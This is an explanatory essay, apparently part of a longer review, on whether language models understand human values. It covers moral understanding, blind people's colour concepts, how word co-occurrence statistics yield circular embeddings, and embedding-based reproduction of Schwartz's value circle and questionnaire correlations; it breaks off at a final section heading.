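A person can understand a value without endorsing it, and vice versa, so evidence of one is not automatically evidence of the other. A historian of religion may be able to explain why a sect forbids lending at interest, predict what its elders would say about credit cards, and notice when a member's argument departs from doctrine. She may do all this better than most members and still think the doctrine is mistaken. A member may hold to the doctrine all his life without being able to explain it.

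In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes what the member lacks. On her account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar but not identical case. Knowledge requires less, since a person can know that an act is wrong because a reliable friend told him, without any idea why it is wrong. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills discusses the possibility that relying on other people's moral judgements seems odd because we ought to use our own understanding instead.

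Hills is concerned with why things really are right or wrong, so the historian, who rejects the doctrine, doesn't have moral understanding of it in Hills's sense. But the historian has the same abilities when it comes to what the doctrine requires, and these are the abilities to look for in a model. A model resembles the man with the reliable friend if it calls lying wrong because that claim appears in its training text. But the text also contains arguments, which the model may have learned to use. One test is to ask the model why covering for a sick colleague is benevolent, then change the case so that the colleague is pretending to be ill, and see whether its reasons and verdict change together.

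*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-person experience matters for moral understanding. Someone who has been betrayed by a friend may grasp something about loyalty that a well-read person misses. If that is right, a model could give good reasons in every new case and still lack part of what people understand.

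### What people blind from birth know about colour

How much someone misses by learning only from other people's words is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have studied it for colour. One view, which the US National Eye Institute (2021) traces to John Locke, is that a person born blind could memorise that marigolds are yellow but could not really understand colour. The argument that a model can't understand kindness because it has only read about it has the same form.

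Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that blind people understand more about colour than Locke thought. Adults blind from birth were less likely than sighted adults to know the colours of particular objects. But they knew that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and that two cars may well not be, and could explain why. They made the same judgements as sighted people even about unfamiliar objects, so they can't simply have memorised facts about bananas and cars.

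In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. The blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. The blind participants seemed to reason from an object's purpose. One explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention, whereas a sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful.

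The researchers also put the questions to a text-only version of GPT-4. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of each group. For the differences within pairs, it agreed with blind participants (0.60) but not reliably with sighted ones (0.23). It gave a sensible reason for the colours of fairy-tale books: illustrations make stories more engaging. But when asked about instruction manuals, it copied the way sighted people talk and referred to the ones it had "seen", although it had never seen any. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has something like a causal theory of why objects look as they do or imitates people by drawing on huge amounts of text.

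Models agree with people more easily when the task requires only associations. In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan analysed ratings of nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. Blind and sighted people gave similar ratings, and a simple word-embedding model trained on fiction partly predicted both groups' ratings. Such a model can place blue towards the cold end of a scale, but it can't explain why a manual has fewer colours than a fairy tale. A model that places benevolence near universalism may have learned only this kind of association.

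People can also learn something from language without using it. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they did not use colour when they grouped the same items. Similarly, a model may not use information about a value even if a probe finds that information in its activations. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* concludes that blind people's concepts are largely similar to those of sighted people but differ in finer details that reflect their sensory experience.

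These studies refute the principle that nobody can understand what they have learned about only through language, but they don't show that a language model understands values. Blind people have other senses, a lifetime of dealing with objects, and other people who correct them when they misuse a word. Language fills one gap in their experience, whereas a model trained only on text has nothing else to learn from. The gap may also be more serious for values. A blind person who reasons about the colours of a children's book knows what it is like to want a child's attention. If understanding benevolence depends on having cared about someone, reading about it may not be enough.

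### Four tests

Researchers can test models without settling these disputes, because the abilities in question can be tested separately. The least demanding test is whether a model represents the relations among values. A model can pass by producing a map of values that matches people's judgements of similarity, or by correctly saying which values tend to conflict. On the conceptual-role view, passing is evidence that the model grasps part of what value terms mean, but it may only have inherited the structure from text. A harder test is whether the model can give reasons for these relations. For example, it should be able to explain why power and benevolence usually conflict, and why they don't when a doctor runs for mayor to reopen a hospital.

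Recognising values in cases that don't name them requires more. Some of the descriptions should also use words that suggest a different value. For example, a manager who sends flowers to a colleague in hospital to find out how long her job will be free is pursuing power, although the gesture sounds kind. A nurse who shouts at a patient to stop him from taking the wrong pills is being benevolent. A model that identifies the value in both cases has learned more than which words go with which value.

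Steering can test whether a model also uses values in its decisions, in tasks where two opposing values could both increase. Decisions that change as the circle predicts would be evidence of functional structure, but not of endorsement, because the historian could also let the sect's doctrine guide her answers if someone asked her to reply as a member would.

Evidence that a model has values of its own would have to include stable priorities. The model should put the same values first when the wording changes, when it has no role to play, when someone argues with it, and when acting on the value means doing worse at its task. Perfect consistency would be too high a standard, since people's priorities also vary with what they are doing. Having stable priorities is also different from understanding values. A filter that blocks every message containing the word "weapon" has a completely stable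 priority but understands nothing about safety. The historian will never put the ban on interest first, but still understands it.

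## How word statistics alone can produce a circle

A model that learned only which words tend to appear near one another could still arrange some concepts in a circle. The best-understood case is the months of the year, which language models represent as points on a ring in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that word counts are enough to produce such a ring. If value words have similar statistics, a value circle in a model could come entirely from regularities in text.

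### From word counts to coordinates

The proof concerns word embeddings such as word2vec, an older type of model that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. These models learn only from co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear within a few words of each other. Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, so the theory compares them with chance. Let P(i) and P(j) be the frequencies of two words, and P(i,j) the frequency of the pair. The score for the pair is

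M(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)].

Suppose "January" and "February" each make up one word in a thousand. By chance, they would make up one pair in a million. If they make up three in a million, their score is (3 − 1) / [½(3 + 1)] = 1. Words that appear together exactly as often as chance predicts score 0, and words that never appear together score −2.

The co-occurrence matrix is the table of these scores for all pairs of words. Karkada and colleagues used the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, so their table has 25,000 rows. An embedding usually has far fewer numbers per word than that, so the model has to summarise the table, which it does using the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one per word, that changes only in scale when multiplied by the matrix. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues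 account for most of what is in the table.

In earlier work, Karkada and others showed that word2vec approximately learns these leading patterns. A word's first coordinate is its entry in the leading eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue, and its second coordinate comes from the next eigenvector in the same way. Anyone who has the table can therefore calculate the geometry without training a model.

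### Why the months form a ring

How often two months appear together in text depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and February appear together about as often as November and December do, and so do December and January, because the year wraps around. In a table of these counts, with the months in order along both sides, each row is roughly the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. A table that follows this pattern exactly is a circulant matrix.

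All circulant matrices of the same size have the same eigenvectors, whatever numbers they contain. These are the Fourier modes, waves that fit a whole number of times into the cycle. To see why, take a cosine wave that peaks in January and reaches its lowest point in July. Multiplying it by the matrix replaces each month's number with a weighted sum over all the months, in which two months at the same distance on either side get the same weight. For a month at angle x and two others at a distance a on either side,

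cos(x + a) + cos(x − a) = 2 cos(a) cos(x).

Each such pair therefore contributes a constant times the month's own number. The constant depends on the distance but not on the month, so the whole sum is the original wave multiplied by a fixed factor.

The same argument works for the sine wave, which peaks in April and has the same eigenvalue. A month at angle x therefore has coordinates proportional to cos(x) and sin(x), which place it on a circle. Faster waves supply further coordinates. Co-occurrence between months falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them, which gives the slowest waves the largest eigenvalues, so a two-dimensional map shows a ring. Adding a third dimension bends the ring into a saddle shape.

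Karkada and colleagues found the predicted ring in word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it returned to the ring when the prompt made clear that it meant the month. The proof doesn't cover models like Gemma, which use context and learn far more than pairs of words. It is striking that they show the same geometry, but this has only been observed, not proved.

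### Ten values on a ring

The same mathematics applies to values if their similarities follow a comparable rule. Imagine ten values in a circle, with a similarity that halves at each step. A value has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours, then 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and 0.03125 with the value opposite. The table is circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves. For a wave that completes k cycles per turn, the eigenvalue is

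1 + 2[0.5 cos(36k°) + 0.25 cos(72k°) + 0.125 cos(108k°) + 0.0625 cos(144k°)] + 0.03125 cos(180k°).

| Cycles per turn (k) | Eigenvalue | Number of eigenvectors | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 2.906 | 1 | removed |
| 1 | 1.754 | 2 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.772 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.496 | 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.353 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.344 | 1 | 5% |

The constant pattern gives every value the same number, and centring removes it. Of the remaining patterns, the two waves with one cycle per turn share the largest eigenvalue. They place the ten values exactly 36° apart on a circle and account for 49% of the variance. Yet the only rule is that similarity halves at each step, with no information about motives, conflicts or choices.

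The share of variance that a circle accounts for depends on how gradually similarity falls, whatever the reason, so a larger share is not better evidence of understanding. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports that two dimensions account for 72.5% of the variance among ten value directions inside a language model. The circle in the example would account for 70% if similarity fell by a fifth at each step instead of by half.

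Centring also creates opposition that was absent from the example's original similarities, which are all positive. It subtracts the average entry, 0.291, from every cell of the table, which leaves neighbours at +0.209 and opposites at −0.259. The cosine between opposite values is then −0.37.

### Round maps without a circle

A map can look circular even when the data contain no cycle. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) explains one such shape, the horseshoe, using votes in the US House of Representatives. The legislators differed mainly along a single line from left to right, but multidimensional scaling drew the line as a curve with its ends bent towards each other. This happens when similarities distinguish near neighbours but all pairs beyond some distance look about equally unlike. The map then cannot show that the ends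 of the line are much further apart than an end and the middle.

Karkada and colleagues derived the same kind of curve for the years 1700 to 2020. Years run in a line instead of a cycle, so their embeddings form an open loop. The loop has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that the word statistics for those years depart from the general rule.

The apparent circle of values could plausibly be a horseshoe. When people sorted values into piles, the circle collapsed to roughly one contrast, between values about other people and values about oneself. If writers mostly distinguished values along that line, MDS could bend it into an arc, which Procrustes alignment could then fit to much of Schwartz's circle. The similarity table distinguishes a line from a ring better than the map does. If similarity halves at each step between ten values, the first and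 last have a similarity of only 0.002 on a line but 0.5 on a ring, where they are neighbours.

Two separate contrasts could also produce a round-looking map. Work that Karkada and colleagues build on shows that two-way distinctions in text, such as male or female and royal or common, place words like "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" at the corners of a parallelogram. If text distinguished values only by whether they concern oneself or others and whether they favour change or stability, the four higher-order groups would sit at the corners of a square in the right order, but the order of the values within each group would be arbitrary. Schwartz's claim that values blend into one another would not hold, although the map might still score well against his circle.

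### Testing for symmetry

The theory therefore needs a direct test of whether co-occurrence depends on distance round the circle. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) provide one in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They also prove more generally that when a set of moves, such as shifting every month by one, leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, the type of symmetry determines which shapes the embeddings can take. Examples include months, musical chords and stars.

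For the chords, the researchers counted which of the 24 major and minor chords occur close together in 371 chorales by Bach. Music theorists have long known that transposing chords (moving them all up or down together) and inverting them (turning them upside down) preserve the relations between them. If these moves also leave the counts unchanged, many entries in the table of counts should be equal. Replacing each set of supposedly equal entries with its average reduced 300 numbers to 19, which still explained 82% of the variation in the table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The embeddings had the predicted shape, which includes the circle of fifths.

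Researchers could run the same test on value words. Ten values form 45 pairs, but only five distances are possible round the circle. Researchers would average the co-occurrence scores at each distance, see how much of the variation among the 45 pairs the five averages explain, and repeat this with the values in random order. For months, the averages explained 87% of the variation. Nobody appears to have published such a test for value words. Pellert and colleagues found a circle, but it comes from the embeddings of questionnaire items, not from how value words co-occur in ordinary text.

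The result could depend on the choice of text, as it did in a study of stars. A language model's activations for 188 stars and constellations lie roughly on a sphere that matches the night sky. Storan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in books and found that objects close together in the sky tended to co-occur in four stargazing guides (131,000 words in total), with correlations from 0.22 to 0.45. They had selected these guides from 24 astronomy books because they showed the pattern, so the correlations overstate how strong it is in astronomy books generally. In a general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long, the correlation was only 0.01, because the names mostly referred to other things.

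Value words often have other meanings. "Power" often means electricity, and "security" often means guards or passwords. Word statistics from moral advice or political argument may therefore form a circle that disappears in an average over all text. If a test on Wikipedia found no circle, the circle in a language model could still come from text. A model that uses context to tell the senses of "power" apart could recover a pattern that simple counts miss.

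Storan and colleagues caution that many families of words will have no such symmetry. The case for it is weaker for values than for months, because the calendar fixes both the order and the spacing of the months, while Schwartz's theory fixes only the order of the values. But uneven spacing need not destroy the pattern. The US states are irregularly spaced, which rules out an exact formula, yet Karkada and colleagues still found that the leading patterns in the states' embeddings varied smoothly from one region to the next.

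### Emotions as a comparison

Emotions are a closer comparison to values than months are, because psychologists arrange both emotions and values in a circle. The axes of the emotion circle are valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated a person feels). Fear, for example, is unpleasant and high in arousal, while calm is pleasant and low in arousal.

Plain word vectors contain much information about these axes. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) combined vectors from GloVe, another method based on co-occurrence, with people's ratings of 13,915 English words. He used regression to find the direction in the vectors that best predicted the ratings of each quality. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance (a feeling of control) and 0.58 for arousal. Plisiecki then derived directions for 27 emotions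 from labelled Reddit comments and compared them with these axes. Joy and admiration were at the pleasant end, while anger and fear were unpleasant and high in arousal.

These results show that the axes can be found in word statistics, but the regression used human ratings to find them. Valence and arousal could be just two of hundreds of directions in which emotion words differ, in which case the emotions would form a ring only if someone picked out those two.

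In *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) tested whether emotions form a ring without such help. They took texts labelled with emotions from a circle of 12 and compared the distances between the emotions' embeddings with the distances round the circle. The correlations were 0.57 and 0.52 for two models designed to produce embeddings, and 0.22 for Llama 3.2 3B, an ordinary language model. Even these figures partly reflect the simpler contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, because their measure of distance adds a fixed amount whenever a pair contains one of each.

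They then trained additional layers to put the emotions on a ring. The correlations rose to around 0.75, but the emotions became harder to tell apart. A score for how well clusters of embeddings matched the emotion labels was 0.72 for one model, compared with 0.76 after training that only separated the emotions. For Llama it was 0.58, compared with 0.73. The scores were lower because 12 emotions spaced evenly on a circle are only 30° from their neighbors, whereas in a space with many dimensions they can all be about 90° apart.

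A psychological circle therefore doesn't appear in embeddings automatically, even when its axes can be recovered from word statistics. The same is probably true of values. A model has to distinguish tradition from conformity to predict text well, and the differences between them add dimensions that a flat circle doesn't have.

### What counts of value words show

Several studies have counted value words in text but have not tested for the symmetry that the theory requires. One of the earliest, by Bardi, Calogero and Mullen, used three words for each value and a century of American newspapers. Words for the same value appeared together more often than words for different values. This is evidence that the words form ten clusters, but it provides little evidence about how the clusters are arranged.

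In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues compiled a much longer list of 1,068 words, each assigned to one of the ten values. They applied it to fiction, blogs, essays and Facebook posts by more than 180,000 people, and mapped how the rates of words for each value varied together across texts. Both of Schwartz's oppositions appeared in every collection they mapped. In three of the five, however, self-enhancement was closer to conservation than to openness, and conservation was closer to self-enhancement than to self-transcendence, a pattern surveys don't usually show.

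These departures are fairly minor, because Schwartz's theory already places self-enhancement between openness and conservation. A shift towards either one changes the spacing of the circle but not the order of the groups. The individual values fit the theory less well. Power and achievement appeared towards the centre of the map in Facebook posts and personal blogs, and universalism and hedonism did so in fiction. A value at the centre has no clear neighbours, so the maps support the two broad oppositions better than they support a full circle.

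In *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) applied the same dictionary to life stories by 106 students in New Zealand. Whether the resulting map fits the theory depends on the measure. The overall similarity coefficient was 0.878, above the 0.85 that *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) gives as the usual threshold for a successful replication. But the correlations for the two dimensions were only 0.41 and 0.46. Achievement and power, which the theory places next to each other, were at nearly opposite ends of one dimension, and security was next to hedonism. Some of this disorder is probably noise, because there were only about 30 value words per student.

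Counting words also misses whether a writer is for or against something. The dictionary counts both "safe" and "dangerous" towards security, since people who care about security can be expected to use both. This makes sense for measuring what someone thinks about, but it treats a warning against greed much like praise of wealth.

Writers often mention opposing values together because they conflict, as in arguments about freedom and security. This is another reason to doubt that text contains the circle. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) describes a system that uses Schwartz's circle to detect values in text. The system penalises pairs of opposing values but doesn't forbid them, because texts can express tension or compromise.

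In the ten-value example, talk of conflict raises the similarity between opposite values, but it would have to be very common to destroy the circle. If opposite values had a similarity of 0.25 instead of 0.03125, the same as values two steps apart, the ring would still come first and would hold 45% of the variance. Once their similarity passes about 0.52, slightly more than that of neighbours, the waves with two cycles per turn come first instead. The map then puts each value on the same spot as the one five steps away, with benevolence on top of achievement. Researchers could measure whether talk of conflict is that common for value words.

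### When the origin in text reflects something real

Counting only value words could also miss a circle that the rest of the vocabulary contains. To test what happens to the months if no sentence mentions two of them, Karkada and colleagues set the score for every pair of months to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce those zeros exactly, but with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a ring in the right order ("May" was left out).

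The information about the order of the months came from other words. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. When the researchers kept only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, and again removed the links between months, the embeddings still recovered the order. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help, because they are not seasonal.

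To explain this, the researchers treat the time of year as a latent variable, an unobserved cause that affects many words at once. In their model, the frequency of each seasonal word peaks at one time of year and falls away from it. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of two words then depends only on how far apart their peaks are. This makes the table circulant for all seasonal words, not just the months. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the links between months changes only 144 entries, so the deletion has little effect in a large vocabulary.

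Values might work in a similar way. Stories about people looking after one another contain words such as "share", "visit" and "forgive", whether or not they name a value, and stories about rivalry contain "win", "boss" and "rank". Benevolence could then end up near universalism even if the two words never appeared together. If so, studies that count only value words examine a small part of what a model can learn from text, and their untidy maps are weak evidence against the circle coming from text.

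A circle learned from text can still reflect something real. "Ski" often appears with "December" because people in much of the world ski in winter, so the ring of months reflects a real seasonal cycle that shaped the text. The value circle could likewise reflect real conflicts between people's motives, which influence what they do and what others write about them. In that case, a model that learned the circle from text would have learned something true about people.

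The latent variable could also be something other than motives. Benevolence and tradition might be close because both come up in writing about families, and power and achievement because both come up in business news. Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment with seasonal words, deleting the links between value words and seeing which other words restore the circle. If words for actions and aims restore it but words for settings and topics do not, conflicts between motives would be the better explanation.

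Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use circular representations of months for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which month comes five months after November. The circle may come from word statistics alone and still help produce the answer.

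## What the wording of value questionnaires already contains

The wording of a value questionnaire could contain some of the value circle before anyone fills it in. To see how much, Pellert and colleagues passed the 57 items of the PVQ-RR through five embedding models and analysed the output as if it were survey data. The best model reproduced much of the structure that psychologists find in people's answers, even though nobody had rated the items.

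### A survey without respondents

Linq-Embed-Mistral, the best of the five models, produces 4,096 numbers for each item. Pellert and colleagues treated these numbers as if they were ratings from 4,096 respondents. They averaged the embeddings of the male and female versions of each item, subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items from each result, then averaged the three items for each value.

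To check whether the three items for a value belong together, they used Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of a scale's internal consistency. For k items that vary equally and have an average correlation of r with one another,

α = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Three items that correlate at 0.5 have an alpha of 0.75, and unrelated items have an alpha of 0. Averaged over the 19 values, alpha was 0.77 for Linq-Embed-Mistral, 0.70 for people, and −0.05 for lists of random numbers.

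They then correlated every pair of values in the embeddings and compared the results with the correlations in the survey of 49 cultural groups. Across the 171 pairs, the two sets of figures correlated at 0.74, so each set accounts for 55% of the variation in the other.

The last step was to draw a map from the embeddings with MDS and fit it to the human map with Procrustes alignment. A congruence coefficient then measured how similar the two maps were on each of their two axes. It is the cosine between the values' coordinates on one map and their coordinates on the other. By convention, a coefficient of 0.85 to 0.94 counts as fair similarity.

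| | Mean alpha | Congruence, first axis | Congruence, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gemini embedding model | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| KaLM-embedding (mini) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| mpnet-personality | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| People | 0.70 | | |
| Random numbers | −0.05 | | |

Only one of the ten coefficients reaches the conventional threshold of 0.85. It belongs to the best model, Linq-Embed-Mistral, which narrowly misses the threshold on the other axis. The other four models miss it on both axes, so the success does not extend to embedding models in general. The result is not simply luck in choosing among five models either, because the researchers included Linq-Embed-Mistral on the grounds that it already led the open models on a standard benchmark of text similarity. The worst maps came from mpnet-personality,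 the smallest of the five, although its developers had trained it on correlations between people's answers to personality items.

The circular layout comes partly from MDS. When the researchers replaced it with principal component analysis, which plots the directions of greatest variation without trying to preserve distances, the values formed similar clusters but in a less circular layout.

### Where the negative correlations come from

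The circle requires negative correlations between opposing values, but raw embeddings rarely produce them. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, give an example from a personality test. In one widely used model, "I am the life of the party" has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with "I make friends easily" and 0.35 with "I keep in the background", which describes the opposite kind of person. Embeddings encode much that the items share, such as being short English sentences about someone's character, which raises all their similarities. Items in the PVQ-RR even share their opening words.

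Subtracting the average removes what the items share. Imagine four items, one from each arc of the value circle, with three numbers each.

| Item | Raw embedding | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Self-transcendence | (3, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Conservation | (3, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Self-enhancement | (3, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |

The first number is the same for every item, so the raw embeddings all look alike. Neighbours on the circle have a cosine of 0.9 and opposites 0.8. The subtraction removes this shared number, and the cosines become 0 for neighbours and −1 for opposites.

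As with centred survey scores, some negative values are bound to appear, whatever the items are about. Once the average is gone, the n vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

0 = |v₁ + … + vₙ|² = Σ|vᵢ|² + Σvᵢ·vⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items. If every vector has length L, the first sum is nL². The n(n − 1) products in the second sum must cancel it, so they average −L²/(n − 1), which makes the average cosine −1/(n − 1). In the example with four items, this is −1/3. For 57 items, it is −1/56, or about −0.018. The figure is approximate for real embeddings. Most models do give all texts vectors of equal length, as *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) confirmed for 28 of 29 models, but subtracting the average makes the lengths slightly unequal.

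This arithmetic also explains the odd result for random numbers. Three items with an average correlation of −0.018 have an alpha of about −0.056, close to the −0.05 that Pellert and colleagues report, so their random baseline measures only the effect of centring.

As in the survey, centring does not determine which pairs become negative. If the self-transcendence and conservation items in the example traded places, the average cosine would still be −1/3, but the wrong values would be opposed. The correlation of 0.74 depends on the right pairs being opposed, so it reflects the items' content.

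The same study also found that subtracting the average greatly widened the range of correlations between items on three personality questionnaires, for one of them by an average of 262% across the five models. This result is less informative, because the range would also widen if the negative correlations fell on the wrong pairs, though Pellert and colleagues take it as a sign that the method works beyond values.

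The oppositions also depend on the other items in the questionnaire. The same problem occurs in brain imaging, where researchers often subtract the average signal of the whole brain. *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons* describes a simulation of three brain areas in which subtracting the average created negative correlations between areas that had been unrelated. When two of the areas were made to correlate, subtracting the average changed the correlations among all three. Similarly, adding ten items about tradition to the PVQ-RR would shift the average embedding and change the correlation between benevolence and power, even if the benevolence and power items kept the same wording.

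The opposition between values in the embeddings comes from differences in topic, not from negation, which embeddings handle badly. The PVQ-RR avoids this problem because it has no reverse-scored items. A useful test would add a portrait of someone who thinks it important never to control other people. If its embedding were close to those of the dominance items, the map would reflect a sentence's topic rather than the person's attitude toward it.

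### Predicting people's answers from the items

Researchers were predicting survey results from item wording before modern language models existed. In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) used two older methods to calculate how similar in meaning the items of several workplace surveys were. One method was based on word use in newspapers and press releases, and the other on a dictionary-like database. The researchers then tested how well these similarities predicted the correlations between people's answers to the items. For a leadership questionnaire with 1,649 respondents, the similarities accounted for 79% of the variation in the correlations. In two further sets of workplace scales, they accounted for 53% and 47%.

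The 79% comes partly from leadership theory as well as from the text. The older methods rated "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar, and they could not detect that an item about an unapproachable manager should correlate negatively with one about good leadership. The researchers therefore made the similarity scores negative for pairs that combined a scale for passive leadership with any other scale, as the theory would suggest. This gave the right sign to 255 of the 264 negative correlations.

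For a personality test, the same methods accounted for only 0.4% of the variation. Arnulf and colleagues had expected a poor result, since test designers try to avoid items that restate each other. Newer models do much better on personality, which suggests that the older methods were also too crude. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, had a language model process a sentence about someone's personality with each of 435 adjectives inserted, and compared the adjectives' representations. The three main dimensions matched those from people's ratings with congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. Neuroticism and openness, two of the five traits in the standard model of personality, appeared only weakly.

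In *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs*, Ravenda, Preti and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress that almost 40,000 people had answered. Similarities between the questions, computed with OpenAI's largest embedding model, correlated at 0.77 with the correlations between people's answers. On a personality questionnaire the figure was 0.67, averaged over separate calculations for the five traits. The figure for BERT, a language model from 2018, was only 0.20.

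The most careful test so far is by Hommel and Arslan, who published a plan and had it reviewed before they collected the data. They first trained an ordinary embedding model on about 570,000 pairs of sentences to give contradictory sentences negative similarities. They then trained it to predict the correlations between people's answers to pairs of survey items. For the test, they chose 246 items that had not been used in this second stage, drawn from a wide range of psychological scales. The main analysis used answers from 387 people.

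| Predicted quantity | Trained model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between items (30,135 pairs) | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Internal consistency of scales | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Correlations between scales (1,568 pairs) | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The numbers are correlations between the predicted and observed values. The result for internal consistency is inflated because 200 of the 257 scales were random sets of items, which are easy to tell apart from real scales. For the 57 real scales alone, the correlation was 0.64. The researchers also departed from their plan in places. Their original rules for excluding careless respondents would have left only 136 people, so they relaxed the rules, but this hardly affected the item results.

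The model makes its predictions using only the text of the items, but it was trained on thousands of people's answers to other items, so its advantage over the original model does not come from wording alone. The original model, which scored 0.33 for items and 0.50 for scales, gives a better idea of what general knowledge of language contributes, although it handles opposites poorly.

### Psychology or the meaning of the items?

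These results support two rival conclusions. One is that embeddings capture human psychology, because people's motives and beliefs shape what they write and a model can recover them from the text. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), GPT-4o reproduced correlations between people's attitudes even when the attitudes concerned dissimilar topics. Similar wording can't easily explain that, so the model must have learned something about which views the same people tend to hold.

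The other conclusion is that questionnaires partly measure the meaning of their own items. Arnulf and colleagues illustrate this with two statements, "Today is Monday" and "Tomorrow is Tuesday". Anyone who agrees with one will agree with the other, so the answers correlate perfectly, but the correlation is not evidence about the respondents' minds. For much the same reason, someone who says she likes working at a company will deny that she wants to leave. On this view, a model can predict the correlations because they come partly from what the items mean.

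A questionnaire can have a predictable structure even if the theory behind it is unsound. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports that GPT-4 estimated how the items correlate with an accuracy of 0.74 for a questionnaire based on a psychiatric manual and 0.69 for one based on astrology.

The Norwegian data complicate the second conclusion slightly. Arnulf and colleagues calculated their similarities from American English and used them to predict answers to Norwegian translations, so the match must come from meanings that survive translation rather than from respondents reacting to repeated words. They conclude that when a survey gives similar correlations in many countries, this may show only that it was translated well. That could partly explain the results of the 49-group survey of values, but it is unlikely to explain them fully, because the response-time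 experiments still found the circle after controlling for how related in meaning people thought the values were.

*COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026) shows how to separate the two explanations, using symptoms of depression and trauma. The 275 people in its two samples had each given an interview and filled in questionnaires about their symptoms. Lin used an embedding model to score how similar each interview was to each of 25 questionnaire items, then correlated the items' scores across people and checked whether this gave the same structure as the questionnaire answers. With one embedding model, the two structures correlated at 0.42 in the first sample and 0.36 in the second. After Lin controlled for the similarity of the item texts, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.13.

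Two nearly identical items about sleep, one from each questionnaire, show why. Any remark about sleep raises the score on both, no matter who makes it or how well they sleep, so the two items correlate even if the interviews contain no information about symptoms. In Lin's simulations, speech with no such information still produced a structure that correlated at 0.47 with the true one. Lin also tested the real interviews with a second type of model, which judged whether a statement supports or contradicts an item. The structures still agreed after Lin paired each interview with someone else's questionnaire.

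The study had little chance of detecting a moderate structure beyond wording, so it does not rule one out. The interviews were informative about individuals, since scores from the second type of model correlated at 0.54 with people's own depression scores in the larger sample. However, the map of the items did not depend on that information.

In the study by Pellert and colleagues, there are no interviews and no people on the model's side. The similarity of the item texts, which Lin removes as a nuisance, is all there is. Their result therefore can't establish what motivates anyone. It is good evidence, however, that the meanings of the items are arranged much like people's priorities, as one would expect from the participants whose map of meaning matched their map of importance at 0.74. (That the embeddings also scored 0.74 is a coincidence, since one figure compares maps and the other compares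 correlations.)

The two conclusions may be less opposed for values than for most traits. "Benevolence" partly means aiming to help someone else, and the theory derives the conflicts between values from such aims. Schwartz and his colleagues also wrote the items to express those aims, so a reader who understands the sentences could work out much of the circle without meeting anyone who holds the values. But *Culture Blind Leadership Research* stresses that wording predicts only how the items relate, not how highly people rate them.

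### Repeated wording, memorised items and weak baselines

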